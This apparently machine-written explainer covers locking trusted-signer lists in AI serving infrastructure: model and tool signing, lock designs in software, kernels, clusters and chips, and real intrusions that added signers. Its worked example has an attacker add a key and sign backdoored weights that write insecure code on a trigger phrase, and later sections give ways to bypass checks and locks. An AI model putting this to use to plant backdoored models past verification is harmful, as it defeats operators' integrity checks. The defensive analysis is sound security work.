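# Locking the list of trusted signers at runtime in deployed AI infrastructure

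## How a signature check depends on the list of trusted signers

A company that runs an AI model in production loads many files it did not write, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the container images that package the surrounding software, plugins, settings, and the machine's firmware. Digital signatures let the company check, before loading a file, that a party it trusts released it and that nobody has altered it since. Every such check relies on a trusted-signer list, which specifies the signers the system accepts and what it accepts them for. Anyone who can edit the list can make any file pass. One proposed remedy is to make the list write-once, so that nothing can change it after startup. How much that would help depends on how the check works and on what an attacker already controls.

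### Hashes, keys and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one bit of a weights file gives a completely different fingerprint, and building a second file with the same fingerprint is infeasible, so two people can check that they have the same file by comparing fingerprints.

A hash does not show who made the file, so a signer generates a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches, but cannot use that key to produce a new one. A matching signature links the file to a key, but does not show that the key belongs to a particular company.

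In *Santa's signatures part 2*, Moore (2021) compares the key used to check a signature to a driving licence, which shows what a person's real signature looks like, and then asks what happens if a thief swaps the licence. If a software updater fetches a package and the key for checking it over the same channel, an attacker on that channel can replace both, and the user is no better off than with unsigned data.

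The standard way to establish who owns a public key is a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a certain name. The authority that signed it may hold a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a key that the verifier accepts without further proof. That last key is a trust root, and the certificates beneath it form a chain of trust. In the scheme described in MIT lecture notes, the client keeps a list of known authorities' keys and accepts any pairing of name and key that one of them has signed. A very short list can therefore let through an enormous number of files, and one bad entry is enough to defeat the check. Signal's *Certifiably "F"ine* explains that on the web, an attacker who compromised any trusted root could issue a false certificate that worked. Signal responded by building a single root of its own into its app, a practice called pinning. Columbia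 University's *PKI* lecture notes add two easier limits: certificates expire, and they can restrict a key's uses, so that a key for the university's website cannot also sign code.

### What a verifier does

The verifier is the program or circuit that performs the check. For AI models, CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, sets out the procedure. A model is usually a folder of files, so the signer hashes each file, writes the names and hashes into one document (the manifest), and signs the manifest. The verifier then does four things:

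1. It finds out which key or identity made the signature and looks for it in the trusted-signer list.
2. It checks the signature on the manifest with that key.
3. It recomputes the hash of each model file on disk.
4. It compares every result with the manifest and rejects the model if any of them differs.

Let L be the list of trusted signers' keys, M the model's manifest and s the signature on the manifest. The verifier accepts the model when verify(K, M, s) = true for some key K in L, and hash(f) = M[f] for every file f in the model. An attacker without a suitable private key has to break the cryptography to get past the last three steps, whereas the first step is a lookup in a configuration file.

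The firmware check in OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, separates whether an image is intact from whether its signer is trusted. Each firmware image carries the public key for its own signature, which a developer can use to check that the image is intact. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* notes that an attacker can trivially sign an image with an arbitrary key, so the chip does not treat the included key as evidence of origin. It requires the key to appear among the authorised keys in one-time-programmable memory. It also limits the use of each key, accepting test keys only while the device is in its test or repair state.

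### What publishers sign, and what operators check

The main standard for signing model weights is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the signing tool in April, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) defined the file format in June. One OMS signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers (which cut text into the units a model reads) and datasets together. The signature sits in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage anything.

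OMS lets users sign with a company's own certificate authority, self-signed certificates, bare keys, or "keyless" signing through Sigstore, an open-source project whose service issues a short-lived certificate to a signer who logs in. With keyless signing, the list of trusted signers holds names. For instance, IBM's *Signature verification* page has users of its Granite models check that the signer used a particular IBM e-mail address, as confirmed by IBM's own login server. Users enter the address and the server on the verifier's command line, so anyone who can edit that command can edit the list.

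Signing varies across the other parts of a deployment. NVIDIA signs all the container images in NGC, its catalogue of AI software. Most agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems, finds that the protocol gives a client no built-in way to verify that a tool is unchanged since its approval. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) describes tool ecosystems that sign whole packages and pin the publishers' keys.

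According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers commonly sign only some of a release, such as weights or container images, and leave templates and configuration files unsigned because they expect to edit them. The attack in that paper works through the unsigned templates, and signing the entire bundle and checking it at inference time would stop it. The list of trusted signers is normally a setting too, so the same practice can leave it unsigned.

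OMS has one large adopter, NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes on NGC since March 2025, and that NGC was the first major model hub to do this. Elsewhere, model signing seems to be at an early stage. IBM calls its model signing experimental, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) is still labeled "alpha".

The available percentages are for related kinds of software, and they are low. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) cites a 2016 count in which about 4% of projects on PyPI, the main Python registry, listed a signature, and a 2023 study that found similarly little signing on the model hub Hugging Face. In DigiCert's *The State of Software Supply Chain Security 2026* (2026), 12% of respondents said they always sign container images, but the answers are self-reported and DigiCert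 sells signing products. When Docker (2025) announced the retirement of its ten-year-old signing scheme, Docker Content Trust, fewer than 0.05% of downloads from its public registry used it. That figure understates signing overall, since many users had moved to newer tools.

A signature offers no protection until somebody checks it, and checking signatures at load time is much less common than signing. NVIDIA's packaged model servers automatically compare checksums of the files they download, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure in which the user looks up the model version, downloads the signature and a certificate, and runs the verifier by hand.

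*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) identifies a structural reason for the lag in KServe, a widely deployed system for serving models on Kubernetes, which runs containers across a cluster. Kubernetes can check signatures on container images when it admits a job, but the usual KServe setup keeps the weights outside the image. A startup component downloads them from remote storage after admission, and nothing verifies them. Kliukovkin has proposed putting the check in that component, and the design was still under community review in July 2026.

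The time it takes to hash a large model is a weaker reason to skip verification than it appears. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) reports that hashing a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor takes several minutes. But Kliukovkin found that hashing a 140 GB download as the bytes arrived added less than 0.1% to the time, while a separate pass after the download added 53%. CoSAI recommends verifying immediately before the model is loaded from disk into memory, which usually means reading the whole file again. An operator who hashes only during the download therefore leaves checked weights on disk for a while before use.

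### A model server with one trusted key

Suppose a company runs a model server that loads weights from a single supplier. The list of trusted signers is L = {K1}, where K1 is the supplier's public key. The server reads this list from disk during bootstrap, the period from program start until the system begins work. From then on, it loads only models that pass the signature check.

Now suppose an attacker can edit the list. The attacker generates a new key pair and adds the public key, K2, so that L = {K1, K2}. The attacker then alters the weights, perhaps so that the model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request, hashes the altered files, writes a new manifest and signs it with the matching private key. When the server loads the model, it finds K2 in the changed list, the signature verifies under K2, and every hash matches the manifest, so the check passes.

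With the original list, the same files would have failed because K1 does not verify a signature made with K2. If the attacker had kept the supplier's old manifest and signature, the hash check would have failed. Adding one line to a configuration file let the attacker pass both checks without breaking any cryptography. The supplier's real models still pass because K1 remains on the list, so the operator sees no outage that might prompt an investigation. A log that records only "verification succeeded" has the same entry for the attacker's model and the supplier's.

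In real deployments, the list can be about this exposed. In NVIDIA's procedure for models, the trusted certificate is a file called cert.pem, which the user downloads with one command and passes to the verifier with another. For agent skills (folders of instructions and scripts that extend an agent), NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* directs users to a certificate in the same online repository as the skills. An intruder who took over that repository could replace both, as with Moore's swapped licence. Users would catch the swap if they had kept an earlier copy of the certificate, but not if they downloaded it afresh.

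### Three ways to defeat the check

Adding or swapping a key, as in the example, is a substitution attack. The attacker needs write access to the list but nothing from the supplier.

In key theft, the attacker obtains or misuses the private half of K1 and signs the altered weights with it. L is still {K1}, so the verifier applies its rule correctly and accepts the weights. No protection of the list can prevent this attack.

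An attacker can also avoid the check by preventing it from running or by making it run on something other than what the server loads. Some configurations already skip the check or ignore its result. Docker Content Trust was opt-in, and Docker notes that a normal image download did not use it unless the user had set an environment variable. Kliukovkin's design has a "warn" mode, meant for migration, in which a model that fails verification starts anyway. Its strict mode has to refuse on every error, including a missing signature, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature file. An attacker can also exploit the delay between check and use. In KServe, the weights sit on a volume that other containers in the same unit may be able to modify after the check.

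Using a compressed model unintentionally bypasses the publisher's signature check. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) point out that a publisher signs the full-precision weights, but people who run models locally typically use a quantized copy, usually made by a third party, with numbers rounded to save memory. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies, and none recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the file bit for bit from the record alone. The third party could sign the copy, but that signature would not show that the copy was made faithfully from the original. An operator who accepts it adds another name to the trusted-signer list with little evidence to justify that trust.

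Some harmful files pass the check without any of this. In a rollback attack, an attacker serves an older release that has a genuine signature and a known flaw. Gutmann (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, lists this attack and malware signed with a compromised key among the threats that designers should start from. The publisher's own release may also be malicious. Aun and colleagues built a validly signed document-reading tool that kept data from earlier calls and slipped it into later requests. The tool leaked data in all three trials, even with signature checks and a pinned publisher key in force. The check had established who published those exact bytes, but a signature can't establish anything more.

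### The ladder of attackers

Which of these routes an attacker can use depends on what they already control. The six possible cases are shown here for the model server that trusts K1.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What that allows |
|---|---|---|
| File writer | Files that the verifier reads | Add K2 to the list on disk, to take effect when the verifier next reads it |
| Administrator | A management interface, with valid rights | Add K2 by the official route, switch the check off, or point the server at other weights |
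| In-process attacker | Code running inside the verifier's process | Change the list in memory, or make the check return "success" |
| System attacker | The operating system | Change any file or the memory of ordinary processes, or replace the verifier |
| Physical attacker | The machine itself | Swap the disk, start other software, or tamper with the chips |
| Key holder | The private half of K1 | Sign altered weights that the untouched list accepts |

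*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that popular AI agents declare their tool servers in ordinary files in the user's profile. A local tool server runs with that user's permissions, so a single bad tool can often rewrite the file that declares all the others. A trusted-signer list in the same folder would be no safer. The paper also notes that "Modify AI Agent Configuration" is already a catalogued adversary technique.

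Kliukovkin treats the administrator as out of scope, because an attacker who can rewrite the service's specification can defeat any check on the files, and only access control on the cluster can help. That is a fair limit for a verifier, but it means security depends heavily on how many people and programs can rewrite the specification.

An attacker can get code running on the server through a malicious model, because some formats for storing weights can execute commands when a program opens them. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) ran a detector on 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face, and it flagged 23. The researchers inspected all 23 by hand and confirmed that they were malicious. Some ran system commands, and some opened a remote connection back to an attacker. At least about one model in 3,400 was therefore malicious, since this counts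 only the models the detector caught.

Whether a malicious model's code runs in the verifier's process depends on how the server is set up. KServe's download component exits before the model server starts, so a signature check placed there would finish before the model's code could run. If a server verifies and loads models in the same process, code from one malicious model can change the list of trusted signers that the server uses to check the next model.

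The positions from file writer to physical attacker are roughly in order of increasing capability, since each can usually do what the earlier ones can. The key holder falls outside this order and may never touch the server. Altered weights signed with K1 will pass the check as long as K1 is on the list, so in this case the operator, rather than the attacker, needs to change the list by removing K1.

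## The case for locking the list at startup

A company changes the signers it trusts when it takes on a new supplier or when an existing supplier replaces a key. For a server that loads models from one or two suppliers, such changes are rare and usually come with enough notice to wait for a planned restart. But an attacker needs to add a signer only once, so supporters of a startup lock conclude that nobody should be able to add one while the system is running. With the lock, the server reads the list at startup and rejects every change until it next restarts.

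Adding one signer to the list is enough to undermine all the checks that follow. In the model-server example, a single line naming K2 let the attacker's weights pass the signature check, and running that check more often would not have helped. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for carrying security checks through a chain of AI-agent components, reaches the same conclusion about longer chains. An attacker with one middle component's key can impersonate that component but must still pass the other checks. If the system accepts the attacker's key as a root, however, the attacker can defeat every guarantee that depends on that root, because the later checks take the root's authority as given.

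For AI systems, the clearest statement of the proposal appears in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026), which describes Enclawed, a gateway that decides which outside tool servers an AI agent may use. Enclawed's list pairs each signer's public key with the levels of data sensitivity that the signer may vouch for. Right after the startup code fills the list, a function called lockTrustRoot() sets a one-way flag, and any later attempt to change the list raises an error. Metere claims that this design prevents anyone from widening the set of accepted signers at runtime.

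A design could have Metere's property by forbidding additions to the list while still allowing deletions. Deleting a key only reduces the set of files the server accepts, so an attacker who deleted K1 would cause an outage but could not get altered weights accepted. The lock in Metere's *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a set of rules for software that loads agent skills, also blocks deletions. That is simpler to build, but an operator who learns that K1 has leaked must restart the server to stop trusting it.

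A lock also shortens the time in which anyone can change the list on a running system. If a server takes two minutes to start and then runs for 30 days, a lock cuts that time from the whole period to at most two minutes. During those two minutes, the server has not yet accepted a request, loaded a model or started a plugin, so an attacker has few ways in. This comparison overstates the benefit, though, because it ignores changes to the file that the server will read at its next start.

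### The procedure

The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
candidate = load(protected_source)   # once, into memory
if not valid(candidate):     stop
if list_already_written():   stop
write_and_lock(candidate)
active = read_back()         # from where the verifier looks
if active != candidate:      stop
serve()
```

The list has to come from somewhere that ordinary programs cannot write. *Mjolnir* (2026) explains in its background on security chips that the first code to run checks the next piece of firmware against a public key fixed in read-only memory, fuses or one-time-programmable memory, and each stage then checks the one after it. A server's signer list can sit at the end of that chain. MITRE's *CWE-1282*, an entry in a public catalogue of design weaknesses, describes the mistake of keeping a reference value in writable memory while assuming it cannot change. The program should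 also load the list only once, because if it validated the file and then reopened it to install it, an attacker could swap the file in between.

Validation should reject a malformed or empty list, expired keys, and any signer the operator did not intend. Unintended signers are hard to detect without outside evidence of the operator's intent, which a signature over the whole list provides. Microchip's *Public Keys*, a chip maker's guidance for its own devices, suggests keeping a separate key for this purpose. The operator would use this key rarely and guard it more tightly than the keys that sign code. Validation should also catch signers left over from development. Enclawed's development bundle ships with three signers that production deployments are meant to replace, and a server that started with them would lock them in.

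The third line deals with a race, because a write-once register keeps the first value written to it. MITRE's *CWE-1223* gives the example of a chip that runs a trusted and an untrusted module in parallel. If the untrusted module writes first, the hardware uses its value and silently ignores the trusted module's. MITRE advises confirming that the register is still unwritten before programming it, and reading the value back afterwards.

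The program has to lock the list before reading it back, because an attacker could change the list between a check and a later lock. It also has to read from the location the verifier will use, since comparing its own variable with itself would prove nothing. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Base*, a guide to the company's sandbox for AI agents, describes a similar routine for some privileged changes to agent settings. The tool replaces the file in one step, verifies it after writing, and stops without reporting success if the verification fails or is ambiguous.

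The server begins work last because anything it handles after that could carry an attack. Metere's rules for skills require the software to lock the list before it reads any skill content, model output or network traffic. Enclawed nearly meets this requirement. Its startup routine runs before the program imports any plugin but, according to Metere's *enclawed* (2026), checks every plugin's manifest before locking the list. Manifests are data, not code, so the risk is small, but a flaw in the code that parses them would give an attacker a chance to change the list before it is locked. Locking the list before the manifest check would remove that risk with no obvious drawback.

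Stopping on a mismatch is the rule that burdens the operator most, since a corrupted file or an ordinary bug can now keep the service down. But if the server only logged a warning and carried on, an attacker could get an unlocked server by causing one error, whereas an outage at least prompts someone to investigate. Metere goes further and forbids any build flag, environment variable or operator override that disables the lock. Enclawed itself fits that rule awkwardly, because an environment variable read at startup selects either a strict mode, which locks the list, or an open mode, which does not. The open mode is the default. An attacker who can set that variable before the program starts can select the open mode and avoid the lock.

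### What the lock changes for each attacker

The table takes the model server that trusts K1 and assumes that it copies its list into memory at startup.

| Attacker | With an open list | With a locked list |
|---|---|---|
| File writer | Adds K2 to the file, and the server accepts it at the next re-read | Has no effect on the running server; K2 counts from the next restart unless validation rejects the edited file |
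| Administrator | Adds K2 through the management interface, with no interruption | Gets an error, but can edit the source and restart the server, or switch the check off |
| In-process attacker | Calls the function that updates the list, or writes to memory | Gets an error from the function; writing to memory still works if the lock is a flag in the same process |
| System attacker | Changes the list, the verifier or both | Does the same, unless the lock sits in hardware that the operating system cannot override |
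| Physical attacker | Swaps the disk or starts other software | Does the same, unless the chip holds the trusted key and checks what starts |
| Key holder | Signs altered weights with K1, and they pass | Does the same, and the operator must restart the server to remove K1 |

The lock helps most against an attacker who can write files and against in-process code that can call functions but cannot write to arbitrary memory. These are realistic attackers for an AI system, where plugins and tools often run with more access than they need. Against an administrator, the lock mainly makes changes to the list more visible, because they require a restart. People notice a restart on a single server that runs for months, but probably not in a cluster that replaces its containers every day.

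Enclawed had the flaw that the in-process row describes. Metere reports that testing during development caught a defect in which a call to setTrustRoot() after startup could replace the real signers with an attacker's. The lock fixed this. The project's 95 adversarial tests, which include attempts to change the list after startup, all pass, and this is good evidence that the function now refuses such changes. It is weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who never calls the function. Metere concedes that native modules, which run below the JavaScript layer, can bypass the gateway's network guards, and they can probably bypass the lock too.

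In Enclawed's largest test, Metere had a language model generate 27,025 distinct tool names and 14,378 forged server credentials, and the gateway refused them all. This result supports the signature check and the list of permitted tools, but it does not test the lock, because the attacker only sends inputs from outside and never gets code into the process. The claim that nobody can widen the signer list depends on the one-way flag and on the assumption that the gateway's own program is intact.

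### Attacks that added a signer

Intruders have used substitution against other kinds of trusted-signer list, and three well-documented cases show what it gave them.

In 2020, intruders entered many organisations through a tampered update to SolarWinds' network-management software, then attacked those organisations' Microsoft cloud accounts. An organisation can set up a federation trust to let its cloud accept logins from another system. The trust specifies a certificate, and the cloud accepts login statements (SAML tokens) signed with that certificate, so the trust acts as a trusted-signer list for people's identities. Microsoft (2020) observed the intruders adding new trusts and altering existing ones so that victims' domains accepted tokens signed with the intruders' own certificates. The intruders then created their own tokens and used them to reach cloud resources and take e-mail.

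The intruders could also make valid tokens by stealing the victim's own signing certificate. Microsoft (2020) lists both methods in its outline of the attack. MITRE's *Domain or Tenant Policy Modification* (2020), from a catalogue of attackers' techniques, explains that what it calls Trust Modification appeals to attackers because they can add a certificate without compromising the existing one. This supports the lock, which removes the route that needs no stolen key. But the same intruders might have responded to a lock by stealing the existing certificate.

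The change was also hard for victims to see. Route Fifty's *Hackers breaking into networks without SolarWinds, CISA says* (2021) quotes a warning from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that the resulting logins could happen outside an organisation's known infrastructure, where its owner would not see them. CISA advised completely rebuilding identity and trust services where the intruders had obtained administrator credentials.

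The second case involves Storm-0501, a criminal group that steals and destroys cloud data for ransom. In August 2025, Microsoft described how the group took over a large company's cloud. It found an account with the highest administrative role and no second login factor, reset the password, and registered a second factor of its own. It then added a cloud domain it controlled to the victim's trusted federated domains, supplying a root certificate it had generated. This let it create tokens for almost any user and act with that user's permissions. The group added the domain immediately after first logging in as administrator, which suggests that it highly valued a way back in that did not depend on one stolen account.

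Azure customers can lock resources to prevent deletion and set immutability policies that stop anyone from overwriting or deleting stored data. These protections blocked Storm-0501's first attempts to delete its victim's data, but the group already held top privileges, so it deleted many of the locks and policies. Some immutability policies survived, and the group resorted to encrypting the data behind them. A lock on a signer list would have the same weakness if the administrator's role included the right to remove it, because an attacker who gained the role would also gain that right.

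ApolloShadow, the third case, is malware that the Russian state group Secret Blizzard used against embassies in Moscow. Microsoft reported in 2025 that the group intercepted traffic at the internet provider level and steered users to a download posing as a Kaspersky antivirus installer. The malware prompted the user to grant administrator rights, then used them to add two root certificates to the computer's trusted stores. Firefox keeps its own list, so the malware also wrote a settings file that made Firefox trust the system's list. The device would then trust sites that the group controlled. Microsoft assesses that this exposed most of the target's browsing in clear text, including some login tokens and passwords.

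The cases are strong evidence that attackers want to add signers and that one addition can give them broad and lasting access. They are much weaker evidence that a lock would have stopped the attackers, because all three intruders had administrator rights before they changed the list. On the embassy computers, a store that was read-only after startup would have blocked the certificate installation, but the malware was already running with full rights, and its last step, creating an administrator account, did not depend on the certificates. In the two cloud cases, the customer does not control when the identity service restarts, so "locked until restart" has no direct equivalent. MITRE's remedies for Trust Modification are to limit who can change trusts and to watch for changes. None of the three cases involved signatures on AI models. The nearest AI example is the Enclawed defect, which testing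 caught before publication and for which Metere reports no attack.

### A wrong key at startup

Locking the list preserves whatever is on it at the time. If K2 is already there, the server will accept the attacker's files for as long as it runs, and the lock will stop the operator from deleting the key even after someone notices it. The harm is greatest when the lock is permanent, because a bad key burned into fuses may last for the life of the device, while one in a program's memory lasts until the next restart.

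The read-back step does not catch this error, because it only confirms that the active list matches the one the server loaded. Validation can catch it only by comparing the list with something the attacker did not control, such as a signature made on a separate machine. Metere's papers mostly leave this check to the operator. Metere treats how a list gets its first keys as a matter of deployment policy, and the skills paper assumes the attacker has compromised neither the operator's signing key nor the program itself.

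This objection limits the proposal more than it refutes it. A server that starts with a wrong key is compromised whether or not the list is locked. Locking only makes the mistake slower to correct. If a restart takes two minutes, the delay is small, so the objection is serious only for permanent locks and for systems that cannot easily restart.

### Waiting for a restart

The file writer's best response to a lock is to add K2 to the stored list and wait for the server to restart after an update or a crash. An attacker who can crash the server can force a restart instead of waiting.

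Services that run many copies of a model server are more exposed than a single machine. Suppose five copies are running, each with L = {K1} locked in memory, and an attacker adds their own key, K2, to the shared configuration. The running copies are unaffected, but when traffic rises and the cluster starts three more, each new copy reads the edited file at bootstrap and locks L = {K1, K2}. All eight servers are now correctly locked, and three of them accept the attacker's weights. Each server's own read-back would pass, but comparing the active lists across copies would reveal the difference.

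So the startup lock also needs a protected source, and an Android bug fix shows one way to build it. Android phones sign certain system files they generate, using a private key held in protected hardware that can be used only during early boot. Before the fix, the software read the matching public key from an ordinary database on disk. According to OmniROM's *On-device signing*, a copy of the 2021 code change, an attacker with access to the file system could alter that public key and the phone would accept it. Because the public key could be changed at any time, restricting the private key to early boot achieved little.

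The fix adds a second secret key with the same early-boot restriction. When the phone creates its signing key, it uses this secret to compute an authentication code over the public key (an HMAC, which nobody can produce without the secret) and saves the code to disk. At each later start, the phone recomputes the code before it trusts the public key. An attacker can still edit the database but cannot produce a matching code. The attacker's program runs only after early boot, when the hardware will no longer use the secret or create another with the same restriction.

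If the codes do not match, Android creates a new signing key and continues. This works because the phone is its own signer. A model server cannot create a replacement for its supplier's key, so it has to stop. It can copy the rest of the design, using either an authentication code like Android's or the separate list-signing key that Microchip suggests. Microchip's scheme also lets the operator make planned changes, since the startup code can install a properly signed update before it locks the list. Both designs must also prevent rollback to an older, genuine list that still includes a key the operator has removed.

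### Settings that decide whether the check runs

Intruders often turn off the signature check instead of changing the list. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls* gives several examples from Windows. The group APT39 disabled a setting that allows only signed code libraries to run. The BlackEnergy malware turned on a boot option meant for testing so that Windows would load its driver. The group behind ApolloShadow, also called Turla, changed variables in the memory of the operating system's core to stop it from checking drivers' signatures.

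A locked list would not have helped against any of these. The first two changed settings that an operator can protect by putting them in the same signed and locked configuration as the list. For a model server, those settings would include whether a failed check blocks loading or only produces a warning, which files need signatures, and where the server looks for models. A locked list is no better than an open one if an attacker can change the mode from "strict" to "warn".

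Turla's method requires the system attacker's level of access, and no setting inside the server can defend against it. Designers usually acknowledge this limit openly. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Base* treats any configuration that an agent can write as untrusted, but it does not cover a compromise of the host's root account, because someone with that access already controls the sandbox.

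## How locks are enforced in software, clusters and chips

A lock on a signer list is a check that some component performs before it allows a change. An attacker who controls that component can skip the check, so the lock stops only attackers with less power than the component. That power depends on the component's layer in the computer. Programs run on the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory and devices, and the kernel runs on the hardware. Each layer can usually rewrite the memory of the layers above it, but not the memory of the layers below.

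Enforcing a lock one layer lower blocks one more kind of attacker, but it doesn't necessarily make the lock last longer, because some chip registers clear at every reset.

| Lock | What enforces it | Who can still change the list | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen list in a Python program | The good behaviour of other code | Any code in the same process | Until the program restarts |
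| List in Hardened JavaScript, a restricted form of the language | The JavaScript engine | Native code, or scripts that ran before the restrictions | Until the program restarts |
| Sealed page of a program's memory | The kernel | The kernel, and code that can use its debugging interfaces | Until the program ends |
| Keys built into Linux | The kernel | Code running in the kernel, or whoever can install another kernel | Until a different kernel starts |
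| Policy files for a Kubernetes cluster | The server that handles all changes to the cluster | Anyone who can edit the files on that server's disk | Not write-once: edits take effect while the server runs |
| "Immutable" ConfigMap, a Kubernetes settings object | The same server | Anyone with the right to delete and recreate it | Until someone deletes it |
| Locked chip registers | The chip's circuits | No software | Until a reset |
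| Locked fuses | The physical state of the chip | Nobody, though some designs let the owner withdraw keys | The life of the chip |

### Inside the program

A model server written in Python can store its list of trusted signers as a frozenset, a built-in type with no method for adding members. If a developer's code later calls `TRUSTED.add(K2)` by mistake, Python raises an error. Hostile code in the same process can still replace the whole set by running `verifier.TRUSTED = frozenset({K1, K2})`, and the verifier uses the new set from its next check.

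Attempts to harden this fail in much the same way. If a flag guards the list, hostile code can set the flag back to False. Python's frozen dataclasses raise an error when code assigns to a field, but one call to `object.__setattr__` bypasses this. Hiding the list inside a function doesn't work either, because Python lets any code overwrite the variables a function has captured. An attacker can also leave the list alone and replace the verifying function with one that always returns True. According to Python's documentation, it is impossible to create truly immutable objects in the language. In 2003, Python's developers disabled rexec, a module for running untrusted code under restrictions, because they could not readily fix its security holes.

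Freezing a list in Python is worth doing because it catches mistakes and stops callers who can only send the server data or call its published functions from changing it. It does not protect against a malicious weights file that runs code when the server opens it, because that code can use any feature of Python.

JavaScript gives a program more ways to lock a list. Nothing in the language reverses `Object.freeze`, and one module cannot access another's private variables. A one-way flag like the one in Metere's Enclawed gateway can therefore be a real obstacle to other scripts. However, all scripts share the same built-in functions, and any script can replace them. If the verifier calls `TRUSTED.includes(key)`, another script can replace `includes` with a version that always returns true. The verifier then accepts K2 even though the frozen list still contains only K1.

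Hardened JavaScript closes this route. A program calls `lockdown()` once, early in its startup, to freeze the shared built-in objects. It can then run each plugin in a compartment, where the plugin can use only the objects the host program gives it. A plugin therefore can't open files without a file-system object, or read or change the signer list without a reference to it.

The order matters because a script that ran before `lockdown()` may already have replaced `includes`. The scheme also doesn't cover native modules or flaws in the engine itself. Still, the engine prevents hostile scripts in a compartment from tampering in ways that hostile Python code can. A Python server gets a comparable boundary only by running the verifier in a separate process, which the kernel isolates from the server.

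### The Linux kernel

Linux 6.10, released in 2024, added a system call named `mseal` that lets a program give up the right to alter part of its own memory map. The verifier writes its keys to a page of memory, marks the page read-only and seals it. The seal is needed because hostile code in the process could otherwise make the page writable again. Until the process ends, the kernel refuses any request to do that or to put another page in its place.

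The kernel's documentation lists some ways to get around the seal. A process can write to its own memory through a special file, `/proc/self/mem`, which ignores the read-only mark, and a debugger can do something similar. Recent kernels have a startup option that blocks forced writes through the file. The seal covers only the page itself, so an attacker who changes the pointer that the verifier follows to find the page can make it read keys from somewhere else. Python suits this technique badly because the interpreter has to update a usage count inside most objects, so a Python server would need to hold the keys as raw bytes.

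The kernel protects some of its own data in a similar way. Developers can mark a variable as read-only after initialisation. The kernel can set the variable while it starts, then makes that memory read-only before the first ordinary program runs. This stops an attacker whose exploit can only write a value to a chosen address, but an attacker who can run code in the kernel can make the memory writable again. Windows can optionally guard against the second attacker by using a hypervisor, which runs beneath the kernel, to enforce the read-only mark.

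Linux also keeps lists of trusted signers, called keyrings. The `.builtin_trusted_keys` keyring holds the keys that whoever built the kernel compiled in, and the kernel uses them to check its add-on modules. No program can add to this keyring, even with root (full administrator) rights, so changing it means building and starting another kernel. A second keyring accepts new keys at runtime, but only if a key that the kernel already trusts has signed them.

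Linux's closest equivalent to a startup lock for ordinary files is the fs-verity keyring. The fs-verity feature makes a file permanently read-only and checks each block against a tree of hashes as it is read from disk. It can also require a signature on the top hash. The startup script loads K1 into the `.fs-verity` keyring and then runs `keyctl restrict_keyring`, after which the kernel blocks further additions until the next reboot. Root can still delete keys, so this is the one-sided lock described in the previous section.

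fs-verity also suits model weights because the kernel checks the data as it is read, so an attacker gains nothing by altering the file on disk between the signature check and the load. But the operator has to sign the weights again in fs-verity's own format, and the kernel does not require any particular file to use fs-verity. An attacker could swap the protected file for an unprotected one with the same name, so the model server must confirm that fs-verity covers the file it has opened.

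None of these locks can restrain root if root can get code into the kernel, which by default it can do by loading a module. Linux therefore has several one-way settings. Once an administrator sets `kernel.modules_disabled` to 1, nobody can load a module or change the setting back until the machine reboots. The kernel's lockdown mode (unrelated to the JavaScript function) blocks other routes from root into the kernel, such as writing to raw memory, and an administrator can raise its level but not lower it.

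With these switches on, the "system attacker" of the earlier tables splits into two attackers, one with only root rights and one who can also exploit a kernel flaw. The first can still replace the model server or edit its files, but only the second can reach the keyrings. Researchers find such flaws regularly, so this boundary is much weaker than the one between software and a locked chip. An attacker with root rights can also reboot the machine with different settings, which only a firmware check can prevent. Since all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the machine's operator has to set these locks, not the team that runs the model server.

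### Kubernetes policies that live on disk

In a Kubernetes cluster, every change goes through the API server, which applies admission policies before storing the change. Operators often check the signatures on container images at this point. The API server uses a webhook to send each new job to an outside service, which holds the trusted keys and accepts or rejects the job. The webhook's configuration is an object in the cluster that an administrator can delete.

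Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, the design document for a new way of loading policies, describes two gaps that follow from this. The first is a bootstrap gap, in which a new cluster accepts requests before anyone has created its policies. The second is a self-protection gap. The API server does not apply webhooks to changes in the webhook settings, because a faulty rule could block its own repair. Anyone with sufficient rights can therefore delete the signature check, and no other policy will stop them.

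Kubernetes announced a remedy, manifest-based admission control, for version 1.36 in May 2026. The operator writes policies as files in a directory on the API server's disk and names the directory in the server's startup configuration. The server then works as follows:

1. It reads and validates every file in the directory.
2. If any file is invalid, or if two files define policies of the same type with the same name, it refuses to start.
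3. It accepts requests only after all the policies have loaded, so the very first request is subject to them.
4. For each request, it evaluates the policies from disk before those that users have created through the API.

Nobody can see or change the disk policies through the API. Disk policies can also govern changes to the API's own policy objects, which closes the self-protection gap. An example rule in the announcement refuses any update or deletion of a policy with a "protected" label. The rule checks the existing version of the object for the label, so an administrator can't bypass it by removing the label first.

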